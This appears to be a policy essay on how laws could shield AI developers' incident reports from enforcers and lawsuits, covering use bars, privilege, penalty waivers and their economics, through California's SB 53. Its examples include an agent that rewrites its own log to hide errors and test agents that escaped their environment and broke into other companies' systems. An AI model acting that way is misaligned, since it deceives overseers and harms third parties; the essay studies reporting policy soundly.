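A use bar limits what an enforcer may do with a report. In aviation, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (14 CFR 91.25) bars the head of the FAA from using reports sent to NASA "(or information derived therefrom)" in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. The words in parentheses make the rule a derivative-use bar, at least on its face. But it binds only the FAA, so it does not restrict a state prosecutor or a passenger's lawyer.

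The bar on using reports does little to limit FAA enforcement. As Air Facts Journal points out, the agency usually has other information about the event, and radar and controllers pick up most serious errors in the air. An AI enforcer has no equivalent of radar, so if it agreed not to use developers' reports, it might have nothing else to go on.

Congress has written use bars that bind many more enforcers into two cybersecurity statutes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical signs of attacks and vulnerabilities, with the government and each other. Two sections of the U.S. Code, *Protection from liability* and the one before it, bar federal, state, tribal and local governments from using an indicator shared with the federal government to regulate a company's "lawful activities". A regulator who thinks a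 developer has broken the law could therefore argue that the bar does not apply. The bar is also limited to indicators, which would probably include the software vulnerability through which an agent escaped its test environment but might not include the invoice agent's tendency to rewrite its own log.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, no government in the United States may regulate the reporting company on the basis of information "obtained solely through reporting" to that agency. Because of the word "solely", the bar does not cover facts that an enforcer also learns from another source.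 The bar also has an exception for any regulator that accepts a CIRCIA report in place of its own required report, so a company that uses this option to avoid reporting twice could lose the protection.

Both statutes let the government use what companies share to prosecute certain crimes, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Schneier wanted prosecutors to apply to OpenAI. Congress presumably had outside hackers in mind, since a company that reports an intrusion is normally the victim. But when a developer's own agent breaks into another company, the developer is the potential defendant. CIRCIA keeps the report out of evidence, so a prosecutor could use it as a lead but could not show it to a jury.

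CIRCIA's reporting duties were not yet in force in early December 2026. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, CISA proposed rules in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final version, and sent it for White House review on 1 October. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies will then have 72 hours to report an incident that "actually jeopardizes" an information system or its data, so a dangerous tendency that engineers have seen only in the lab would not qualify.

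### Evidence that grows out of a report

The hardest question for any firewall is how to treat evidence that an enforcer would not have found without the report. The US Supreme Court addressed this question for criminal law in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). A court had ordered several people to testify before a grand jury, in return for a promise that the government would not use their testimony, or anything it found by following up that testimony, against them. They refused, arguing that the government should have to give up prosecuting them altogether for the matters covered by their testimony. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could still prosecute witnesses it had forced to testify, but would have to prove that its evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

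The burden of proof matters because the evidence about where a case came from is in the prosecutors' files, so witnesses would have little chance of proving that an investigator got a lead from their testimony. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, doubted that even prosecutors acting in good faith could trace every lead inside a large office.

His doubts seem justified by the case of Oliver North, a former White House aide who testified to Congress on television in 1987 under this kind of immunity. Prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided the broadcasts, but some of their witnesses had watched them. An appeals court overturned North's convictions in 1990, largely because the trial court had not established that what those witnesses said was unaffected by his testimony to Congress. The prosecutor later dropped the case.

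*Kastigar* does not itself protect an AI developer. It rests on the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, which corporations do not have, and it concerns testimony the government has compelled. A legislature that wanted a derivative-use bar for developers would have to enact one and decide who must prove what. The aviation rule does not assign the burden of proof or define "derived".

North's case also suggests that barring derived evidence can conflict with the purpose of reporting. A neutral recipient should spread a report's lesson as widely as it can. Once it has warned every developer about agents that alter their logs, almost any engineer or customer who later gives evidence on the subject may have read the warning. If an enforcer had to show that the warning had influenced none of them, one report could make the developer nearly impossible to penalise. A statute could avoid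 this by defining derived evidence narrowly, as evidence that the enforcer found by using the confidential report. The enforcer could then still use anything that people noticed after reading a published, de-identified warning. The developer would get less protection, but customers who heeded a safety alert would keep their chance of a remedy.

### Keeping a report out of private lawsuits

A regulator's promise doesn't bind an injured customer, so the developer needs privilege, which restrains courts and everyone who litigates in them. The broadest American example is in medicine, under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can report an error to a patient safety organisation, a specialist body that the federal health department has certified to collect and analyse such reports. The report then becomes "patient safety work product", which courts, licensing boards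 and regulators generally cannot demand and patients cannot use in a malpractice suit. In a criminal case, a judge can release the report after a private review if it contains evidence of a crime and that evidence is material and not reasonably available elsewhere.

The privilege covers the analysis but not the facts, so a patient's lawyer can still obtain the patient's chart and any other record that the hospital keeps for its ordinary purposes. Much of the litigation has therefore been about documents that serve two purposes. State laws often require hospitals to record or report the same errors that they disclose to a patient safety organisation, and courts have disagreed about whether the federal privilege covers those records.

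In 2012 an Illinois appeals court in effect sided with the hospitals when it refused to enforce a subpoena from the state's licensing department. The department wanted reports of medication errors by three pharmacists, which the pharmacy chain Walgreens had prepared for its patient safety organisation. Kentucky's highest court reached the opposite result in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), in which the family of a woman who had died after spinal surgery sought the hospital's incident report. The court held that the privilege did not cover what state rules required hospitals to keep, including such reports. Two years later the same court softened its position and allowed hospitals to keep the material in the protected system if they also met their state obligations. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court sided with patients, who have a right to records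 of medical errors under the state constitution.

AI developers would face the same dispute as soon as a state required them to document incidents. CIRCIA keeps out of evidence only the report itself and the drafts and other documents that the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing it. Test logs, engineers' messages and bug tickets stay available to plaintiffs, as does a memo that engineers wrote partly to fix the flaw and partly to report it. Lawyers would tell engineers to write one document for the repair and another for the recipient, and to put their guesses about the cause only in the second. This is more work, but it lets engineers be frank in the second document.

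Some statutes protect a company from lawsuits over the act of reporting a flaw, but not over harm the flaw causes. The 2015 Act bars any suit against a company for sharing an indicator in the prescribed way, and CIRCIA bars suits based solely on the filing of a report. Neither provision would stop a customer who lost money from suing over the faulty agent.

A law on criminal-justice research, in an earlier edition of the U.S. Code (2010), goes to the other extreme. Information that researchers collect under it about an identifiable person is "immune from legal process", and nobody may use it in any judicial, legislative or administrative proceeding without the consent of whoever supplied it. Such wording would cover subpoenas, committee hearings and lawsuits. It suits research better than product safety, where the person reporting a danger may have sold the product to the public.

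### Letting the violation stand but waiving the penalty

A sanction waiver limits only the punishment an enforcer can impose, not the evidence it can use. Under the FAA's circular, the agency can still find that a pilot broke the rules, and the finding goes on the pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence. The pilot must also have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years and be able to prove that they reported to NASA within the 10-day limit.

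The first condition would cause the most trouble for AI developers. *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982) was the leading interpretation for many years but no longer is, according to Rotor & Wing International. The appeals court held that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. In its example, someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they did not intend the spill. Developers make many choices of the second kind. OpenAI chose to weaken its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, although it did not intend the intrusion. Under *Ferguson*, a waiver might not have covered the intrusion.

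The waiver also has a weaker legal footing than the use bar, which is a regulation that the FAA can change only through a formal process. The waiver is agency policy, set out in a circular with a disclaimer that it lacks "the force and effect of law".

### One flaw, three routes

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent discovers in testing that the agent alters its own log. The developer breaks a rule on accurate record-keeping by failing to correct the log, and reports the problem on 3 March. The recipient sends other developers a warning that does not name the company. An enforcer could then learn of the flaw in three ways. An employee of the recipient might carelessly forward the report to the enforcer. An engineer at a rival company might recognise the product from the warning and telephone the enforcer on 20 March, suggesting which logs to demand. Or a customer who has heard of neither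 the report nor the warning might complain on 5 April that the agent's log did not match the bank's records.

The table shows what the enforcer could do if the developer had only one of the six protections.

| Protection | Copy of the report | Tip prompted by the warning | Unrelated complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential identity | Can use it after working out whose agent it describes | Can use the tip and the logs | Can use it |
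| Public-records exemption | Cannot get it by public request, but can use the forwarded copy | Can use the tip and the logs | Can use it |
| Use bar | Cannot rely on it | Can use the tip and the logs | Can use it |
| Derivative-use bar, broadly defined | Cannot rely on it or follow it up | Cannot use the tip or the logs it led to | Can use it after proving that it was independent |
| Privilege covering regulators and courts | Cannot put it in evidence | Can use the original logs | Can use it |
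| Sanction waiver | Can find a violation but not impose a fine | Same | Same, if the developer reported in time |

The choice of rule matters most in the middle column. Under an ordinary use bar, the developer's report leads to the warning, the warning leads to the tip, and the tip leads to the investigation that catches the developer. A developer that foresaw this might not report. Under a broad derivative-use bar, the enforcer would have to ignore a genuine lead about a product that is still paying invoices. Under the narrower definition suggested above, the enforcer could use the tip, because the rival's engineer relied on the published warning and not on the confidential report.

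The problem is harder if the enforcer receives all three. Suppose it read the forwarded report on 10 March and demanded the logs two weeks later. The customer's complaint in April is independent, but by then the enforcer has the logs and has decided the case is worth pursuing. Under the *Kastigar* rule, it would have to show that the complaint alone would have led it to the same evidence. It could give the complaint to investigators who had seen nothing else and have them start from scratch. That works in a large agency, but a small AI unit might not have enough specialists for a second team.

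The customer's position is almost the same in every row, because only privilege affects a private lawsuit. Even then, the customer can ask the court to order production of the original logs.

### Where firewalls give way

The simplest way around most of these rules is to subpoena the developer. The enforcer does not need the recipient's copy if the same facts are in the company's own email. Even a strong privilege seldom covers records that existed before the report, because one that did would let a company hide its ordinary files by sending copies to the recipient. Enforcers can therefore often reconstruct a report's contents if they know there is something to look for.

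Another weakness is that a promise binds only whoever made it or, if it is written into law, whoever the legislature has power to bind. If a federal AI agency announced a policy like the FAA's, the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October could ignore it. An act of Congress could bind them, as CIRCIA does, but not a foreign regulator. The European Commission can demand documents from developers that sell their models in the EU, even if an American statute protects reports filed in Washington. A developer could send different information to each government, but the regulators would eventually notice the gaps. International agreements might help, though a government that gives up evidence to encourage reports abroad gets only part of the benefit.

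Victims' reports can also expose a developer. CIRCIA's use bar protects the company that files the report. If CIRCIA's reporting duties had been in force in July and had applied to Hugging Face, a report from Hugging Face naming OpenAI's server would probably not have protected OpenAI.

Inside a government, information also reaches enforcers through colleagues. Under the U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government*, the 2015 Act requires the real-time system for indicators to pass them automatically to all "appropriate Federal entities", including the Justice Department. In the programme that airlines run with the FAA for their own staff, an FAA representative sits on the committee that decides whether to accept each report. If the committee rejects a report, the employee who sent it may face enforcement, as Corporate Compliance Insights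 explains. An inspector who has read a rejected report may also examine that employee's work more closely without quoting the report. A ban on using reports can't easily stop them from influencing where an inspector looks. Having separate staff and recording who opened which file would do more to prevent this.

A leak could weaken a report's protection. Under CIRCIA, a regulator that read about an incident in a newspaper could argue that it had not learned of the incident solely through the protected report. The medical rules are better here, because patient safety work product generally stays privileged even after an improper disclosure, and the person responsible can be fined. A similar rule would matter more for AI reports, which hackers have good reason to steal. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of 23 experts, some of whom warned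 about both data leakage and attacks on the reporting systems.

A firewall can also expire. Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The Act protects information that companies shared before a lapse, but a company considering sharing during one has no such assurance. Industry groups warned in July that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal over free-speech concerns.

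The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, and the House's annual defence bill would replace it with one lasting through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first step towards a vote on a funding package that might include the defence bill, but its text was still under negotiation, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). A developer that reports a flaw may face a lawsuit over it years later, so relying on protection that Congress renews a few months at a time would be unwise unless the law clearly preserves that protection for reports already made.

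### When the details name the developer

Confidentiality works for pilots because there are so many of them. A reader would need about 17 yes-or-no facts, each halving the number of candidates, to identify one pilot among 100,000, but only three to identify one AI developer among eight. A reader might be able to identify the developer just from knowing that the model was unreleased, that hundreds of copies were working together and that the test concerned hacking.

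A useful report would contain far more than that. Pustozerova and colleagues list what a full description of an AI agent may include, such as its permissions, memory, code, the amount of text it can take in at once, the tools it uses and their versions, and the messages it exchanged with other agents. Their list is mainly for attacks on agents, but they suggest that the same description could serve for events like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Investigators need these details because an agent's failure usually develops over many steps. But each detail also reduces the number of products the report could be about, and a specialist who knows the companies' products might recognise one from its tools alone.

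Readers may also be able to identify the reporter from other sources. Suppose OpenAI had reported to a neutral recipient on 20 July, and the recipient had circulated a warning about test agents that stole credentials from a site hosting AI models. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion by AI agents four days earlier, so readers would have known which event the warning described. Hugging Face also had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, and the recipient could not have removed that by editing the warning.

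One possible remedy is to aggregate reports. The recipient could publish nothing about a type of flaw until at least three developers had reported it, and then describe only what the cases had in common. Two reports would be too few, since each company would recognize its own case and might guess the source of the other. However, waiting for three would delay warnings. If only eight companies build such systems, a third report might take years or never come, and other developers most need the first report of a new danger.

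Delay makes a report harder to connect with a particular model or news story. It also protects commercial plans, because a rival learns less from the weaknesses of a model that its maker has already replaced. But other companies may keep running systems with the same flaw. If OpenAI had reported confidentially in July and the recipient had waited six months before sharing the report, Anthropic might not have started looking for break-ins by its own models until January 2027.

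The most promising remedy is for the recipient to pass on only the type of control that failed. In a warning about the invoice agent, the recipient could explain that an agent had permission to edit the log used to check its work, and recommend storing logs where agents cannot change them. For Anthropic's incidents, the recipient could explain that a test environment everyone believed to be offline was connected to the internet. Neither warning requires naming the model or describing how its developer trained it. Other developers could check their own systems the same day. However, they would learn little about why a model tries to conceal its mistakes, and a flaw that comes from training may reappear in a form that the original control does not catch.

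The recipient could also privately ask every developer the same question, including the one that reported. For example, it might ask whether any of their agents can alter their own logs, and whether any has done so. The question alone would not reveal which company had reported, and the answers would show how common the problem was. Developers might still guess which one it was, especially if one of them had recently withdrawn a product. The approach also depends on candid answers, which need as much legal protection as the original report.

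## When relief from penalties makes firms report, and when it backfires

A firewall reduces the harm a report can do to a developer, but the developer will still weigh that harm against the consequences of staying silent. Economists have studied this choice since the 1990s, mostly among polluters, and US regulators have tried several forms of penalty relief. The results are mixed. Relief can lead companies to report problems, but often their least serious ones.

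### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Suppose the invoice agent is already on the market when its developer discovers that it alters its own logs. Also suppose that an enforcer that learned of the flaw would fine the developer $10 million, and customers who sued would win $40 million. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover the flaw on their own, in which case it would pay both. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore $10 million (20% of $50 million).

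Now suppose the enforcer waives the fine for any company that reports, but customers' lawyers can get hold of the report. The developer puts the chance of a successful lawsuit at 90%, so the expected cost of reporting is 90% of $40 million, or $36 million. That is $26 million more than the expected cost of keeping quiet, so the developer will keep quiet despite the waiver. The enforcer would have to pay it the $26 million difference to make the two options equal.

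If the report is also privileged, the chance of a lawsuit falls back to 20%, because customers can sue only if they discover the flaw some other way. Reporting then costs $8 million, which is $2 million less than silence. The developer needs both protections, because with privilege but no waiver it would also pay the $10 million fine, for a total of $18 million.

This calculation assumes that the developer cares only about the average outcome, that the enforcer keeps its promise, and that there is no extra penalty for concealment. It also assumes that reporting takes no staff time, loses no customers and does not force the product off the market. The result depends most on the chance of outside discovery, as the table shows. Costs are in millions of dollars.

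| Chance of outside discovery | Silence | Report with fine waived | Report with fine waived and privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 36 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 10 | 36 | 8 |
| 50% | 25 | 36 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 36 | 32 |

A waiver of the fine alone makes reporting cheaper than staying silent only if the chance of discovery is above 72%. If the report is also privileged, reporting is always cheaper, but the firm saves only the waived fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, which is $5 million at a 50% chance and $200,000 at 2%.

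### A discount that preserves deterrence

Forgiving the whole fine may be more generous than necessary. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be. In their basic model, an authority checks each person with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on anyone it catches breaking the rule. The expected sanction is therefore *ps*, and people break the rule if they gain at least that much.

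The authority then offers a smaller sanction, *r*, to anyone who confesses. A violator will confess if *r* is no greater than *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, every violator confesses, but the expected sanction for breaking the rule stays the same, so it deters the same people as before.

The authority saves money because it doesn't have to check companies that confess. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies break a rule, and the authority checks one company in five at $50,000 per check. Without confessions, it makes 200 checks, which cost $10 million. If all 100 violators confess, it checks one in five of the remaining 900, which is 180 checks, and saves $1 million. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one.

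For the invoice company, the right fine for reporters would be 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. A privileged report already costs $8 million, so this fine would make reporting cost the same as silence, and a slightly smaller one would make reporting cheaper. A full waiver makes reporting more attractive, but it also reduces the expected cost of having the flaw from $10 million to $8 million. The discount should be larger when detection is less likely. If the chance of discovery were 2%, the fine for reporters should be no more than $200,000.

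Reporting would save little on checks in AI, because no US agency routinely inspects developers. Processing reports also costs money, and Kaplow and Shavell show that this expense can outweigh the saving. The main benefit of an AI scheme would be the information in the reports, which their model leaves out, although they mention that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

### Early repair, and companies that avoid looking

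Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds that self-reporting leads to earlier repair. Polluters that report always clean up, while those that keep quiet clean up only if an enforcer catches them. With a 20% chance of discovery, four out of five silent polluters would never clean up. AI developers are somewhat different, because they can fix their agents in secret and often have commercial reasons to do so. But a secret fix does not help other developers whose agents have the same flaw, or customers who have already relied on false logs.

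The companies discussed so far knew about their flaws. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, consider companies that could find out about theirs but would prefer not to. During a costly review of its Colorado brewery, Coors discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. The state, which would not otherwise have known, used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. Other companies could conclude that Coors would have been better off not looking.

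A company that investigates itself is more likely to be fined, because the investigation creates documents that an enforcer can demand and informs employees who may talk. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that under ordinary fines this discourages investigation in two ways. If the company finds a problem that is too expensive to fix, it has only increased its chance of being fined. And because a company that has not looked is less likely to be caught, it gains less from finding and fixing a problem than the public does.

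Their solution is to fine companies more heavily if they have not investigated. An enforcer can't easily see how hard a company looked, but it does know how it caught the company. In their example, the enforcer catches 30% of violators that investigated themselves and 15% of those that did not. Internal documents help to expose 70% of the violators caught after investigating themselves, but only 20% of those caught without having done so. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when documents played a part and eight times the harm when they did not, a company expects to pay exactly the harm whether or not it investigates. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and a third.)

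A legislature might find this hard to accept, since it means a smaller fine for a company whose own files show it knew about the danger. Criminal law usually treats such knowledge as a reason for harsher punishment. But the underlying problem clearly applies to AI. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it chose to review its test transcripts. A developer that never tests whether its agents can hack has no such transcripts and nothing to report. A waiver limited to reported flaws gives it little reason to start testing, and even less if the waiver requires a prompt fix and the developer doesn't know how to fix what it might find.

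### What companies told the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995, after several companies complained that they had been treated like Coors. The policy offers relief from penalties to companies that report violations under their own names to the EPA itself, rather than to a neutral party. An environmental fine usually has one part that reflects the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers what the company gained by not complying. Under the policy, the EPA can waive all of the first part but still collect the second. It also will not recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions.

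Full relief has nine conditions. The company must have found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, not through monitoring that the law already required. It must report within 21 days, before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation anyway, and in most cases fix it within 60 days of discovery. It must also prevent a recurrence and co-operate with the agency. Repeat violations do not qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm, may have posed an imminent danger or broke the terms of an order. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction.

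The 21 days start when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. If an AI scheme copied this rule, one engineer's message about odd log entries could start the 21 days before any manager knew of the problem. A later start would allow more time for investigation, but managers could then delay the deadline by avoiding being told.

The EPA considered its Audit Policy a success, announcing in 2000 that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with the agency's ordinary enforcement cases from the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of the ordinary ones. The average fine, before any reduction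 for reporting, was $5,674 per self-reported violation, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases.

The telephone company GTE, for example, reported 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA waived the $2.38 million penalty for the seriousness of the violations and charged GTE only the $52,264 it had saved by not complying.

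Pfaff and Sanchirico show how the structure of the fine could produce this pattern. If the chance of discovery is 20%, a company that stays silent can expect to pay 20% of the full fine on average. A company that reports pays only the part that recovers its gain, so it will report only if that part is less than 20% of the total. For GTE, that part was about 2%. A factory that saved millions by not installing a filter would probably do better to stay silent.

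Lawsuits could have the same effect. A private plaintiff generally can't sue over a reporting failure that the company has disclosed and corrected, but illegal emissions may support a claim. Some companies may also have reported minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. The data were not enough to separate these explanations, and they omit any company that audited itself, fixed what it found and told nobody.

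Developers might therefore use an AI waiver to report missing paperwork and incomplete test records, but not agents that deceive their users. This selective reporting would be more likely if the enforcer also took back the revenue a product earned while it had the flaw. But letting developers keep that revenue would reward them for delaying the report.

### Who reports, and what they do afterwards

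The evidence is less clear on whether stricter enforcement brings companies forward. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use it and were caught breaking environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made disclosure more likely, though large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones. In separate work, however, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that regulators had to put considerable effort into enforcement to get companies to take part. The first study's control group may explain some of the difference. Every company in it had been caught and so had attracted some enforcement, which meant the study could not compare disclosers with companies that nobody had checked.

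Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators moved enforcement effort away from companies that disclosed violations, apparently treating disclosure as a sign that a company was policing itself well. This lighter treatment seemed justified, because companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their legal compliance and their environmental performance.

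This is the best evidence that a sanction waiver can do more than excuse violations, but companies chose to disclose, so some may have been improving already. Fewer inspections could also lead to fewer recorded violations, which makes the evidence on pollution more convincing than the evidence on compliance. In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution at facilities with clean records, but no such improvement at those with more problematic records. An AI enforcer that relaxed its checks on every developer that reported could therefore wrongly relax them on the developers that most need checking. Leading developers also have short compliance histories, so the enforcer would have less information to tell them apart.

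### Cartels, doctors and data breaches

Relief seems to have worked best against price-fixing. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member of a cartel that confesses before an investigation begins, provided it meets certain conditions. In a 2009 study of all the department's cartel charges over 20 years, the economist Nathan Miller estimated that leniency had increased the cartel detection rate by 62% and reduced the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%. Nobody can count the cartels that were never caught, so these figures depend on his model of how cartels form and collapse. But they are consistent with the number of cartels discovered, which rose after the policy began and later fell below its earlier level.

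Leniency works by making each cartel member afraid that another will confess first and leave it to face prosecution, so the offer itself increases the chance of discovery. An AI developer that finds a flaw in its own model has no accomplices to fear. The closest equivalent is an employee or outside evaluator who also knows about the flaw and could report it first.

Cartel members faced the same problem with private lawsuits as the invoice company. A company that confessed avoided prosecution but still owed its customers triple damages. In 2004 Congress reduced this to the actual loss for confessing companies that help the people suing them. Reducing damages is an alternative to privilege, since victims get the evidence and some compensation. But it might not be enough. Cutting the invoice company's liability by two-thirds would reduce the cost of an unprivileged report from $36 million to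 $12 million, still $2 million more than staying silent would cost.

Doctors also seem to care about legal exposure. In one survey, 72% of physicians said that legal protection would make them more likely to report errors. This is weaker evidence than the cartel study because it measures what doctors thought they would do, rather than what they did. The question also didn't mention the extra paperwork, which made it easier to agree that protection would help.

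Legislators could instead require companies to report, as state laws on data breaches do. In 2023 the legal scholar Aniket Kesari used differences in the timing and content of these laws to estimate their effect on identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Requiring companies to tell consumers had little effect by itself, but also requiring them to notify a state regulator reduced complaints by about 10%. Laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches increased complaints by about 4%. Mandatory reporting can therefore help without any waiver if the reports reach somebody able to act, though requiring too many reports may backfire. But stolen data often leads to fraud that victims notice, so hiding a breach is riskier for a company than hiding a flaw seen only in a lab.

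### Moral hazard

The standard objection to relief is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. Suppose better testing before release would have cut the chance that the invoice agent had its flaw from 50% to 10%. If the flaw's expected cost to the developer is $10 million, the developer should be willing to spend up to $4 million on the tests. A full waiver and privilege lower the expected cost to $8 million, and that limit to $3.2 million. If reporting also ended the developer's liability to customers, the tests would save it nothing in fines or damages.

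By August 2001, five American states had made companies' environmental audits privileged, one offered immunity from penalties, and 20 offered both, according to the EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico cite. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, which they attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity increased pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent it, and led to more government inspections. States that passed sweeping laws may have differed in other ways that affected pollution. Still, the results suggest that moral hazard depends on how much relief a law gives, and that modest relief can do more good than harm.

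Supporters of protected disclosure can reply that relief can be conditional. The EPA denies relief to repeat offenders, so a company can't keep breaking the same rule and avoiding penalties by reporting it. The agency can also recover what a company gained from a violation, and it requires companies to fix the problem. An AI scheme could adopt similar conditions and exclude deliberate conduct.

However, each condition gives the developer another reason to doubt that it will get the waiver. Suppose the invoice company's report is privileged, but there is a 30% chance that the enforcer will decide the company missed a condition and impose the full fine. Reporting now costs $8 million plus 30% of $10 million, or $11 million, so silence is cheaper again. In this model, a developer will report only if the chance of losing the waiver is lower than the chance of outside discovery. Vague conditions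 such as "prompt" or "good faith" could therefore discourage reporting more than strict ones with a clear deadline. An enforcer could reduce this doubt by telling a developer whether it qualifies before the developer gives its name.

### When outsiders cannot see the flaw

The same arithmetic supports a more basic objection that Justin Philip Flores raised in an August 2026 comment on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article about the proposed SAFE exchange. Air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake without a report, so immunity is worth something to the pilot. The public learns of AI failures mostly when developers choose to disclose them, he argued, so immunity gives an oversight body little leverage. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, called this a "very good point" but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record.

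Flores is largely right about flaws that developers see only in their own tests. If the chance of discovery is 2%, a waiver with privilege saves the invoice company $200,000. If reporting costs $1 million in staff time and lost sales, the company will stay silent. Privilege would also have to be almost perfect, because if reporting raised the chance of a lawsuit from 2% to 2.5%, the extra expected liability would cancel the saving.

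He is less clearly right about failures that reach other companies. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems on its own, although two of Claude's victims noticed nothing.

One response is to punish concealment more heavily. With a 2% chance of discovery, the extra penalty would have to be at least $40 million to make up the remaining $800,000. The California law's maximum of $1 million per violation would add only $20,000 to the expected cost of silence. Very large penalties would give companies another reason not to look for flaws, unless the law also punished failure to test.

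Outside audits could raise the chance of discovery, and in this example the waiver would be worth the $1 million cost of reporting once that chance passed 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with secure access to developers' internal information, including how they train models and make safety decisions. Most outside assessments now rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal what a developer found in its own tests. The proposal has four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two are not yet feasible. Near-term audits could therefore make concealment riskier without reliably exposing a developer determined to hide something.

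Audits could also worsen the problem that Coors faced, because an auditor who reads test records will find the most flaws at the companies that keep the best records. To avoid penalising those companies, the auditor would also have to check whether each developer ran the tests it should have.

Protection may still matter when the chance of discovery is low, because some developers may want to warn the industry or hope that others will warn them in return. With a 2% chance of discovery, the invoice company could expect to lose $46 million in fines and damages by reporting without protection, but only $800,000 with a waiver and privilege. Few companies would pay $46 million to warn their competitors, but some might accept the smaller loss.

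## What AI laws and bills do with a developer's report

The AI laws passed so far mostly penalize developers for staying silent and do little to reduce the risks of reporting. They require developers to report the worst incidents but leave enforcers and injured customers largely free to use the reports against them. The laws differ on who receives a report, whether the recipient can punish the developer or pass the report to someone who can, what limits its use, and whether reporting reduces the penalty.

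Congress has passed no such law, so the American rules come from the states. California's law has been in effect since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### California's emergency office

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

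The office normally coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires, and SB 53 does not let it fine anyone. In that respect it resembles NASA in the aviation system. But NASA withholds pilots' names from the FAA. The California office may send a developer's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". SB 53 does not stop it from sending the report to the attorney general, who can sue a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue for up to $1 million per violation.

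Under SB 53, the office must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security before passing a report on, but it need not consider whether the report will incriminate the developer. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and competitors can't get them that way. However, the law doesn't bar the use of a report against the developer or make it privileged. It also preserves existing rights and remedies, so an injured customer can still ask a court for the report.

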